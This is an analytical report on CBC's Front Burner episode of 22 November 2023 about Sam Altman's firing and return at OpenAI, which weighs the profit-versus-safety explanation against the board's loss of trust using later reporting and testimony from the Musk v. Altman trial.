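# CBC's Front Burner on Sam Altman's Firing and Return at OpenAI, November 2023

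## The episode and the five days it covered

*Chaos at OpenAI: did profit and safety collide?* is an episode of *Front Burner*, the daily news podcast of CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. It came out on 22 November 2023 and runs for 22 minutes and 16 seconds. The guest is Steven Levy, editor at large of the technology magazine WIRED, who had written about OpenAI for the magazine. The episode is about Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, whom the board dismissed on Friday 17 November. By the following Tuesday night the company had agreed to take him back.

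This report's account of the episode is based on the short description CBC published with the audio, which podcast directories reproduce. In it, CBC asked why "a board tasked with keeping AI in check" had just fired Altman, and "who controls the artificial intelligence that could change our world". The wording of the first question already suggests an answer, since a board with the job of restraining AI would presumably act in order to restrain it. The episode's title suggests this more strongly by proposing a collision between profit and safety. The question of control is easier to address because OpenAI's legal structure and the events of that week bear on it directly.

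The notes mention only the firing, so they don't show whether Levy and the interviewer also discussed Altman's return. OpenAI announced the deal for his return late on 21 November in California, which was already early morning on the 22nd in eastern Canada, so people who listened on the day of release may well have known he was coming back.

CBC did not return to the story that year. The *Front Burner* feed for November 2023 contains only this episode on OpenAI. The next day's episode was about Javier Milei, the new president of Argentina, and none through early March 2024 concerned Altman's return. Earlier, in May 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had discussed the dangers of advanced AI on *Front Burner*. OpenAI came up again in February 2024, when the company unveiled its video generator Sora, and in May 2026, when CBC devoted *Elon Musk vs OpenAI* (2026) to the trial of Musk's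 lawsuit against the company.

*Front Burner* began in October 2018 as a podcast with episodes of about 20 minutes, hosted by Jayme Poisson, a former Toronto Star investigative reporter. *Guiding us through the hot story of the day* (Allemang, 2018) profiled Poisson in the show's first months. She described the job as a chance to "ask smart people their position on complicated issues". An interview with one well-informed journalist about a developing story fits that description. The format is for explaining news, and a guest in Levy's position could explain only what reporters had found out by then.

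It is uncertain who interviewed Levy. The notes don't name the interviewer, and Poisson was not hosting every day that autumn. CBC named Tamara Khandaker as host in September, and later that month wrote that Poisson "returns" to interview Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. Listener reviews on Chartable, a podcast site, praise a change of host to Daemon Fairless (19 October) and his work on the show (2 November). CBC called Fairless a "guest host" in its *Front Burner* notes for 21 February 2024. This does not establish that he interviewed Levy on 22 November, and CBC had used at least four guest hosts in the spring of 2023 alone.

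### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and to make sure all of humanity benefited. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes OpenAI's own, more economic definition: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The research needed far more computing power than donations could pay for, so in 2019 the charity created a subsidiary that could take investors' money.

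This was the capped-profit company. Investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond it would go to the charity. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a legal commentary first published on a Columbia Law School blog, outsiders and employees who invested signed a partnership agreement under which the charity's board governed the company and the company had to serve the charity's purposes. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they had accepted in writing that the directors might one day put the mission ahead of their returns. That concession had become significant by the autumn of 2023, when the business was reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

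Microsoft invested in a subsidiary of the capped-profit partnership, which kept majority ownership while Microsoft held a minority stake. Microsoft had pledged $1 billion around the time of the 2019 restructuring and billions more since. *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board* (Crouse, 2023) put its stake at 49 percent of the for-profit branch. The investment did not give Microsoft a seat on the board. Three days after the removal, Confino (2023) observed in Fortune that Microsoft and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, still could not tell OpenAI what to do.

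Besides the power to hire and fire, the directors had a less visible power over Microsoft. They decided if and when OpenAI had reached AGI, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*. That decision had commercial consequences because Microsoft's perpetual licence covered only OpenAI technology short of AGI, as the technology analyst Ben Thompson noted in a commentary excerpted in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a running collection of press reports and reactions from those days.

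In November 2023 the nonprofit board had six members. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors without equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research institute.

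OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board had six members, so a majority was four. It had been larger at the start of the year, but the investor Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left, and nobody had replaced them. Because Brockman was Altman's close ally, removing Altman required the votes of all four other directors, including Sutskever, who worked under Altman, and all four voted for it.

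So on paper any four of these six people controlled OpenAI, whatever its investors, staff or customers wanted. (The arrangement has since changed: OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, alongside a recapitalised commercial company, OpenAI Group.)

### From the removal to the agreement

The directors fired Altman on a video call at around noon, California time, on Friday 17 November, minutes before they told everyone else. Brockman chaired the board but had no part in the decision. In its public statement, *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023), the board wrote that it had carried out a "deliberative review process" and concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities, and that it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead.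 Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, immediately became interim chief executive. Brockman was to give up the chair but keep his job at the company.

The board's statement contains little about profit or safety, the themes of the episode's title. The word "safety" occurs twice, both times in a list of the functions that Murati already led, and "profit" occurs only as part of "nonprofit". The board gave no example of what Altman had concealed or misstated. It connected the decision to OpenAI's purpose in general terms, recalling that OpenAI was "deliberately structured" to advance its mission and describing the defence of that mission as the board's fundamental responsibility. This is equally compatible with a dispute over safety and with a board that had simply stopped believing its chief executive, though the second reading is closer to the statement's wording.

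TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal* reported that Brockman resigned as president later that same Friday. Three senior researchers also resigned: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team assessing potential risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor.

By Saturday 18 November, investors and OpenAI executives were working to bring Altman back. Alex Heath and Nilay Patel of The Verge, citing a source close to Altman, reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman and Brockman return, but had then wavered and missed a 5 p.m. deadline. Many employees had planned to quit if there was no deal by then. A source in Altman's camp had an interest in making the directors look defeated and indecisive, so the report is better evidence that talks were under way than that the board had agreed to these terms.

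On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Bloomberg, in an account included in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*, reported that the talks stalled over the board's role and membership. This was the hard part of any settlement because Altman wanted the directors who had dismissed him gone. They could reverse the dismissal with a vote, but to leave, they would have had to hand control of the charity to successors they trusted to keep it independent.

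That night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, co-founder and former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Murati, who had sided openly with Altman and had held the post for two days. Shear had publicly argued for slowing AI development drastically, writing that if the current speed was a 10, the industry should aim for a 1 or a 2. His appointment is better evidence of whom the board wanted next, and who was willing to accept, than of why it had dismissed Altman, although it made it easier to believe that the quarrel was about caution.

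The directors' position weakened quickly on Monday 20 November. Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Levy and his WIRED colleague Will Knight were among the reporters who covered the letter. Sutskever was the only one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman to sign it, and he wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

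Shear gave those three little protection. He had promised an investigation into the removal, and according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the shakeup, he threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Talks went on through Tuesday 21 November. Late that evening in California, OpenAI posted on X that it had reached an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive. Fortune (2023) and other outlets working on Eastern time dated the post to early Wednesday, so some chronologies put the return on the 21st and others on the 22nd. Shear, whose tenure had lasted about as long as Murati's, said he was "deeply pleased".

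The agreement provided for a new initial board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors behind the removal who stayed on; Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Neither Altman nor Brockman returned to the board at this stage, and Altman accepted an inquiry into his conduct.

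Altman formally returned on 29 November. In messages to staff that day, included in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor confirmed that Murati would return as chief technology officer and that Brockman was again helping to run the company. They also announced that Microsoft, the company's largest investor, would have a non-voting observer on the board. This was a modest gain for Microsoft, which had no place in the boardroom before Altman's removal. Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee the inquiry, and on 8 December Taylor named the lawyers who would conduct it, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of the firm WilmerHale.

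## The view that profit and safety collided

The argument for the explanation in the episode's title starts with the cost of building AGI. Karen Hao, a contributing writer at The Atlantic, made this argument in an interview for *The Saga at OpenAI* on the day CBC released the episode (Hendrix, 2023). By her account, the founders set OpenAI up as a charity because they believed AI should be developed without any tie to profit, but they then chose research so expensive that they had to take investors' money through the capped-profit company.

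The money made OpenAI dependent on Microsoft. OpenAI used only Microsoft's data centres, Hao said, and Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, which it used to sell its Azure cloud service to other businesses. Much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment consisted of computing power. A charity in that position has less freedom to slow down in practice than it does formally, because its research runs on the investor's machines and the investor has already promised the results to customers.

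The unusual structure also attracted both people who wanted to build products and people who trusted the charity to stop the commercial work if it ever became dangerous. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, each group saw it as proof that they had been right. The first group saw from its 100 million users how much money the technology could make, while the second noticed that people were using it in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways. According to Fortune (2024), hundreds of new employees then joined, many of them from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier staff had come from AI research and safety. The directors' duty to the charity's mission did not change as the staff became more commercial.

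Hao thought the split had reached the top of the company. Altman and Brockman came from the startup world and wanted to keep launching products. Sutskever increasingly believed that superintelligence was close and that avoiding catastrophe had to come first. On this view, when the directors fired Altman, they used their power as intended.

The quarrel began before ChatGPT. Hao told Big Think that the two camps first clashed over GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI initially declined to release. She calls the camps "boomers", who expect AGI to bring utopia, and "doomers", who fear it will destroy humanity. The doomers wanted to advance the research quickly but release nothing, to give themselves time to make the models safe. Both sides softened a little after an open-source version of GPT-2 appeared and no disaster followed.

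The cautious camp at OpenAI objected to releasing the results of research, not necessarily to the speed of the research itself. A company with investors and customers has to release something, so commercial pressure directly affected the issue on which the two camps disagreed.

### Levy's view of OpenAI that autumn

Levy had spent much of 2023 reporting on the company for *What OpenAI Really Wants*, the cover story of WIRED's October issue, published in September. In it, he wrote that building AGI seemed to excite OpenAI's researchers more than making it safe. Asked about this in an interview with the newsletter C_NCENTRATE around the time of publication, Levy said that the researchers were putting a lot of effort into safety and believed they could achieve it, but that the idea of superintelligence "gets their blood hot". He found it paradoxical that some of them saw a real chance of AGI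 wiping out humanity and had decided, without asking anyone else, that the risk was worth taking.

Hao described two camps, whereas Levy described a conflict within individual researchers. If Levy was right, it would be hard to divide OpenAI's staff into profit and safety camps. He also explained why people at the company thought releasing products could make AI safer. They tested each model before release, but they believed that nobody could build perfect safeguards in advance and that large numbers of users would expose weaknesses the company could then fix. Altman's side therefore had its own safety argument, which was also convenient for the company because it needed customers.

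C_NCENTRATE also asked Levy whether anyone could challenge OpenAI. Levy said he had pressed Altman on how the company would know it had reached AGI and had received vague answers. The rest of his reply was about regulation and the public's choice between risk and reward. He didn't mention the nonprofit board, which challenged the company's leadership two months later. Levy made these comments in September, before the firing, so they don't show what he told CBC in November.

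### What reporters knew and what they inferred

The Atlantic published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", by Hao and Charlie Warzel, on 19 November, while Altman was still negotiating. Hao and Warzel had interviewed ten current and former employees. Some readers thought the article explained why the board had acted. Willison (2023), a software developer, wrote on his blog the next day that it "strongly supports the theory" of a deep disagreement over commercial speed versus cautious progress.

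Hao was more careful when Hendrix asked her on 22 November whether the reason for the firing was still unknown. She replied that "we have no idea, absolutely no idea". The board had not explained itself, and she did not know who was behind the leaks to the press or whether Sutskever had initiated the removal or merely delivered the message. Earlier in the same conversation, however, she had said that the leadership clashed and the board ended up acting on it. Her interviews were good evidence that the factions existed, but she inferred that their conflict led to the vote.

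Hendrix suspected that the safety explanation would benefit OpenAI whether or not it was true, because a company whose directors fear its inventions would seem to have powerful ones. This is a reason to be wary of how quickly the explanation spread, and perhaps also of the best-known rumour of those weeks. On Thursday 23 November, a day after the *Front Burner* episode, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a new AI that could threaten humanity. OpenAI then acknowledged a project called Q* in an internal email, according to Fortune (2023). The system could reportedly pass basic mathematical tests, which some staff considered a possible breakthrough. The email is good evidence that the project existed, but it does not show whether the letter influenced any director's vote.

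The New York Times interviewed more than 25 people for a longer reconstruction, also published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. Near the start, the reporters call Altman's removal the culmination of years of tension between people alarmed by AI and people who saw it as a chance for profit and prestige. They don't attribute this view to anyone, and it reads as their own interpretation of what they had heard.

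Their sources made narrower claims. Two people familiar with the directors' thinking said some of them worried that ChatGPT's success was at odds with creating safe AI. This directly supports the collision theory, but it describes a general unease and doesn't connect it to any particular decision. Three people said the board was concerned about a project to make AI chips, which Altman had discussed with investors in the Middle East in September. The project was commercial, but the directors' complaint was that Altman might not be telling them all his plans.

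The Times reporters also described a dispute over a research paper that Toner, an OpenAI director, published in October. She and her co-authors praised Anthropic, a rival AI company, for delaying a product and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's most successful product, had seemed to provoke. Altman told her that the paper could cause problems while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's handling of data. The two did disagree about commerce and caution, and said so, but the reporters give a more personal reason for the decision to fire Altman. Some directors had come to believe that he was trying to set them against one another.

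Toner made the clearest statement of the board's priorities after the firing. On the afternoon of 17 November, the directors held a call with about 15 OpenAI executives. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them that it could not be their duty to let the company die. Toner replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". Her reply fairly described what the charity's structure allowed, though few corporate directors could have said it. It shows how much commercial damage she thought the mission could justify, but not what had persuaded her to remove Altman. On the same call, the directors said that Altman had lied to them but that they could not give details for legal reasons. Reporters therefore had to infer the motive from what they already knew about OpenAI, and they knew most about the tension between its business and its mission.

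The influence of money is much easier to document in Altman's return than in his firing. By the day after the firing, customers were considering rival services and Google was trying to recruit OpenAI's staff. Microsoft, which had committed a total of $13 billion, backed Altman. Commercial interests had clearly prevailed by 21 November, but that does not show that the board fired Altman to resist them. Investors and employees would have had the same reasons to want him back if the directors had dismissed him over something unrelated to safety.

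### Hao's book and *Front Burner*'s later episodes

*Front Burner* covered OpenAI again on 6 August 2025, with Hao as its guest, in CBC's 33-minute episode *Inside OpenAI’s zealous pursuit of AI dominance* (2025). She had by then published *Empire of AI*, the book she was working on in 2023. The episode notes describe how Altman won Musk's support by comparing the plan for OpenAI to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. According to the notes, the episode also covers the company's inner workings and its technology's harm to people and the environment. The notes refer to "very public controversies" but don't mention the firing.

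Hao had much more evidence for the book than for her first article. Big Think reported that she interviewed more than 260 people, including some close to the company but not employed there. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, counted some 90 current and former employees among her sources. She still attributed Altman's removal to a rift among OpenAI's leaders, according to Big Think's account of the introductory chapter. Altman's side thought that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to build AGI, and the other side feared that private capital would keep AGI from serving its purpose. Hao gave a similar explanation when asked about the firing in a May 2025 interview, in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*. She described the long conflict between boomers and doomers over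 how fast to build and release the technology.

The new reporting filled in the step that Hao could only infer in 2023. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes at length from an Atlantic article that she adapted from her book. In it, Sutskever tells three board members that he doesn't think Altman is "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Murati also has a larger part. Hetzner and Ivanova write that the book makes her concerns and Sutskever's central to the removal, and describe these as concerns about Altman's alleged fixation on paying the bills at the expense of transparency. Fortune (2025) described a similar shift in the wider reporting, from the board's concerns about communication and safety towards senior executives' doubts about whether Altman was suited to the job.

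Hao also wrote that, shortly before the removal, Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". The directors had already found that he had not been forthcoming about a range of issues, including a breach of protocol at the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases. This supports the collision view more strongly than anything in the 2023 reports, because it concerns an actual safety procedure and an apparent wish to move faster. It is also a complaint about candour, and the same facts would have troubled a board with no particular fear of AGI.

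Sutskever's own grievance fits the episode's title less well. People familiar with his thinking told Hao that he believed Altman's behaviour was harming OpenAI by both preventing sound decisions about safety and slowing down research. His wish to reach AGI sooner makes it hard to place him simply on the side of caution. By the summer of 2023 he was spending half his time on safety, after years devoted mainly to making AI more capable, and he struck people around him as both a boomer and a doomer. He resembles the researchers Levy had described that September more than he does a faction leader.

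Hao has made a larger change of mind about OpenAI's origins. She told Big Think that she once thought the company began with good intentions and took a wrong turn, but now believes the urge to dominate was there from the start. In her view, Musk and Altman disliked Google's lead in AI and wanted it for themselves. The charity helped them recruit researchers and win public goodwill when they could not compete with Google on money. If she is right, the collision theory is wrong to assume that OpenAI began with a sincere mission and that investors later pulled it off course, but I would not go that far on this evidence.

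 People can want to beat a rival and also fear what the rival might build.

Hao doesn't doubt that the fear of AI at OpenAI was genuine. Some of the people she interviewed spoke with trembling voices about systems killing their families within a few years. She objects that both camps concluded from their beliefs that they should control the technology themselves. In her view, Altman's removal was a struggle between two small groups over who would be in charge, with the public excluded either way. She had already told Hendrix in November 2023 that almost everyone in the world had no say in the matter. Her argument is a more direct answer to CBC's question about who controls AI than to the one about profit and safety.

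*Front Burner*'s next episodes on OpenAI dealt with other disputes. The episode of 26 February 2026 covered the company's decision not to alert Canadian police to a user whose ChatGPT account it had suspended for describing gun violence (CBC, 2026). Staff had debated telling the police, and the user later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The danger came from a person using an existing product and had little to do with the fears about AGI that divided OpenAI's leaders in 2023.

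The episode of 4 May 2026 came closer to the old question. Its guest, New York Times technology correspondent Mike Isaac, was covering the trial of Musk's lawsuit in Oakland, California. In its notes, CBC summarised Musk's claim as a betrayal of OpenAI's original mission in pursuit of profit, and the company's reply as "sour grapes" over its success after he left. Altman won the case that month, as PBS's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026) reported. However, Musk's complaint was about what OpenAI had become, and even if the company had drifted from its mission, that would not establish why its directors dismissed Altman.

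## The view that the board could no longer trust Altman

In November 2023, several people who had spoken with the board or served on it denied that Altman was removed because of a dispute over safety. On 18 November Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff after talking to the board that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices and came from a breakdown in communication. Two days later Shear wrote on X that he had asked about the reasons before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. When Toner left the board at the end of the month, she wrote that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not been trying to slow its work.

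Lightcap and Shear had no vote, and both needed to calm staff and customers. Toner did vote, so her denial carries more weight, although she had a reason to make it because critics were accusing her of wrecking a company out of fear of AI. Shear's wording rules out only a fight over a particular model or launch, so the directors could still have lost faith in Altman partly because of what he told them about safety. The examples missing from the board's public statement came out over the next two and a half years.

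### Toner's account

Toner first spoke about the removal at length in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. As Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024), she said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said the directors took so long to act because he always had an innocent-sounding explanation, but all four who fired him eventually decided they could not believe what he told them. She also disputed the theory that a technical advance had frightened the board, which counts against the rumours about Q*.

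Toner's best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. Her later sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit was slightly different. She said she first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about not being told of the release, as Khaleej Times reported in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, but she and Toner agree that nobody told the board beforehand. Failing to inform the directors is less serious than lying to them, but it kept them from overseeing the launch.

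Toner's other example concerned her October 2023 paper praising Anthropic. She said that after the paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. The directors were already discussing whether to fire him, so the paper cannot have started the dispute, but by her account the episode further damaged their trust in him. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

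Altman was not alone in objecting to the paper. Sutskever gave a deposition (sworn questioning before a trial) on 1 October 2025, and discussion sites similar to *LessWrong* later published long excerpts.

In the deposition excerpts posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever called Toner's paper a strange thing for a director to publish and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. Altman therefore had an arguable case for wanting her to go. Toner objected to the lies she believed he told to get her removed, and on that point she was describing a dispute over her own board seat.

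### Sutskever's memos and Murati's screenshots

Sutskever wrote the longest criticism of Altman while Sutskever was still OpenAI's chief scientist. He confirmed in the deposition that he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo, in which he began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also sent the board a separate memo criticising Brockman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reviewed the memos for The New Yorker in 2026, described about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents with explanatory text. The two page counts are probably compatible, since the 52 pages cover only the memo about Altman.

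The independent directors had asked Sutskever for this material. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, after conversations in which Sutskever had already told the directors his view of Altman. Sutskever wanted the board to dismiss Altman. He sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussions.

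Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He attributed that change to several departures, presumably those of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd. This helps explain why the board removed Altman in November 2023, even if there was no dramatic lie or dangerous discovery that month.

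Sutskever's evidence was less solid than the memo's length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he did little to check what she told him. When asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him to speak to the people named in the memo. For example, he wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Altman has consistently denied that Y Combinator fired him.

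Some of the complaints also describe an evasive manager more clearly than a dishonest one. Sutskever considered it lying when Altman told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for never giving a firm answer when Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. In the deposition, Sutskever said he felt overall that Amodei's conditions were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

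But he did not disown the memo, and he had no obvious financial reason to stand by it. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he still held a stake in OpenAI when he testified at the trial, and that he put its value at about $7 billion. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

Murati's position is harder to interpret. In recorded testimony, she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he undermined her as technology chief. But Khaleej Times also reported that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully. Field (2026) wrote in The Verge article *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that her documents mostly make her own story more confusing. Murati told Farrow and Marantz that the board had asked for feedback and that everything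 she shared was accurate.

She may have wanted the directors to restrain Altman and been dismayed when they fired him. If so, her statements are consistent, and they weaken any claim that the evidence left the board only one choice, since she supplied much of that evidence without wanting him fired.

### What later reporting added

Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published a reconstruction of the removal in March 2025, drawn from her forthcoming book on OpenAI and based on insiders' accounts. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, dates the vote to 16 November, the day before the directors told Altman. It also reports that they were surprised to learn he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund whose profits would not go to OpenAI's investors. Altman said he did not benefit from it. The directors would still have a fair complaint if they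 had to find out for themselves who owned a fund with OpenAI's name.

OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever, who had not spoken to Hagey for the article, about two of her statements. Sutskever confirmed that he had been waiting for the board's balance to change. He denied that he had expected employees to cheer the firing, and said he had thought they would not feel strongly either way.

For the New Yorker investigation, published in April 2026, Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people with direct knowledge of how Altman does business, and spoke with Altman more than a dozen times. They also had Sutskever's memos and over two hundred pages of documents connected with Amodei, including his private notes. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions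 and manipulations". They found no single decisive proof in it. Amodei had left OpenAI in 2020, so his notes support the claim of a long-standing pattern but are poor evidence of why the directors fired Altman three years later.

Farrow and Marantz also reported an old private agreement under which Altman would resign as chief executive if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. The board was alarmed when it found out, because dismissing the chief executive was the board's job. All three men confirmed the agreement, though Brockman called it informal and said Altman had offered it unprompted. Sutskever was also a party to the agreement, so it is awkward to hold it against Altman alone.

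On a call after the firing, the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him saying he couldn't change his personality. One director took this as an admission that he lied and would keep lying. Altman told The New Yorker that he did not recall the exchange and might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. He attributed much of the criticism to a habit of avoiding conflict, especially early in his career. That habit would explain why he told two colleagues different things, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that he gave directors false information.

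### The testimony in *Musk v. Altman*

Much of this became sworn testimony in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner, in video testimony, said there was "no one single cause" and spoke of a pattern in Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. She also cited his manipulation of board processes and concerns raised by two members of his management team, presumably Sutskever and Murati.

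In a recorded deposition, McCauley told the court that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman said, and that it was hearing of a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She also described repeated crises caused by his behaviour. Sutskever, testifying in person on 11 May, confirmed that he had written the memo. He said he later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, which does not imply that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

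Altman took the stand the next day. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and he replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He said there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", Wang reported. He answered several specific accusations by saying he was not aware of them or had not heard the testimony. His denial was about intent, and he could have given the directors inaccurate information without meaning to mislead them.

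Musk's side had an interest in presenting Altman as a liar, and its lawyers chose which witnesses to question about his honesty. On 18 May the nine-person jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury deliberated for two hours, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advisory verdict. Because the verdict was about a deadline, it neither supports nor undermines the directors' account of why they fired Altman.

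### Which products had passed safety review

Some of the allegations concern safety reviews, and so bear directly on whether trust and safety were separate issues. The Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, was responsible for these reviews. The directors did not observe its daily work and depended on others to tell them what it had approved.

By Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was preparing to release. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Farrow and Marantz date the meeting to December and report that Toner had asked for the documentation. The unapproved features included one that let users adapt the model to specific tasks and another that deployed it as a personal assistant. This is a strong example because Altman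 made the statement to the directors and one of them checked it against records, though it doesn't establish whether he knew the statement was false.

As McCauley left that meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about a breach in India. Microsoft had made an OpenAI model available there without completing the required review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings. Hagey writes that Microsoft was testing GPT-4, while Farrow and Marantz say it released an early version of ChatGPT, but both say the board did not hear about the breach from Altman.

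The third allegation concerns events in 2023 involving a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the committee (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Sutskever gave the episode its own section in his memo. Farrow and Marantz report that Murati checked with Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, who replied on Slack that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was not a big deal.

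Kwon's message supports Murati's claim that the statement was wrong, but does not rule out a misunderstanding. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had once thought he knew, based on what Murati told him, and said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge was.

Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on charities, to consider a harsher version of the episode, in which Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that none was necessary. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion rested on facts he had been asked to assume, but his reasoning is sound. Safety reviews exist because nobody knows beforehand whether a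 product is safe, and directors cannot judge from a good outcome whether the next report will be accurate.

McCauley made a similar point about OpenAI's structure. She had believed it could resist pressure from investors, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. If Altman had told the directors in 2022 that two of the three features lacked approval, they could have debated the safety risk with him and either delayed the features or accepted it. Instead, he told them that the committee had approved everything, so they didn't know there was anything to dispute. A board can therefore lose trust in a chief executive over safety without ever having the specific disagreement that Shear denied.

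Some of the complaints do not fit this pattern. The Startup Fund and the conflicting promises to executives would have troubled the directors of any company. Distrust accounts for more of the evidence than concern about safety does, though that concern explains why these directors thought the distrust so urgent. McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" just as doubts were growing about the board's ability to oversee the business. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Altman's conduct did not create an environment suited to building safe AGI.

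The directors had also heard complaints about OpenAI's priorities that were unrelated to Altman's honesty. After the release of GPT-4, Jan Leike, who led safety research at the company, emailed board members that it was putting products and revenue ahead of safety. According to Sutskever, on the weekend after the firing the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, but said the others were much more favourable. He remembered Toner as the most supportive, and did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. The directors' interest is weak evidence of why they had fired Altman, because by then they badly needed someone to run the company. But they were willing to consider handing OpenAI to the rival that Toner had praised for its caution.

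## The view that the removal was unjustified or mishandled

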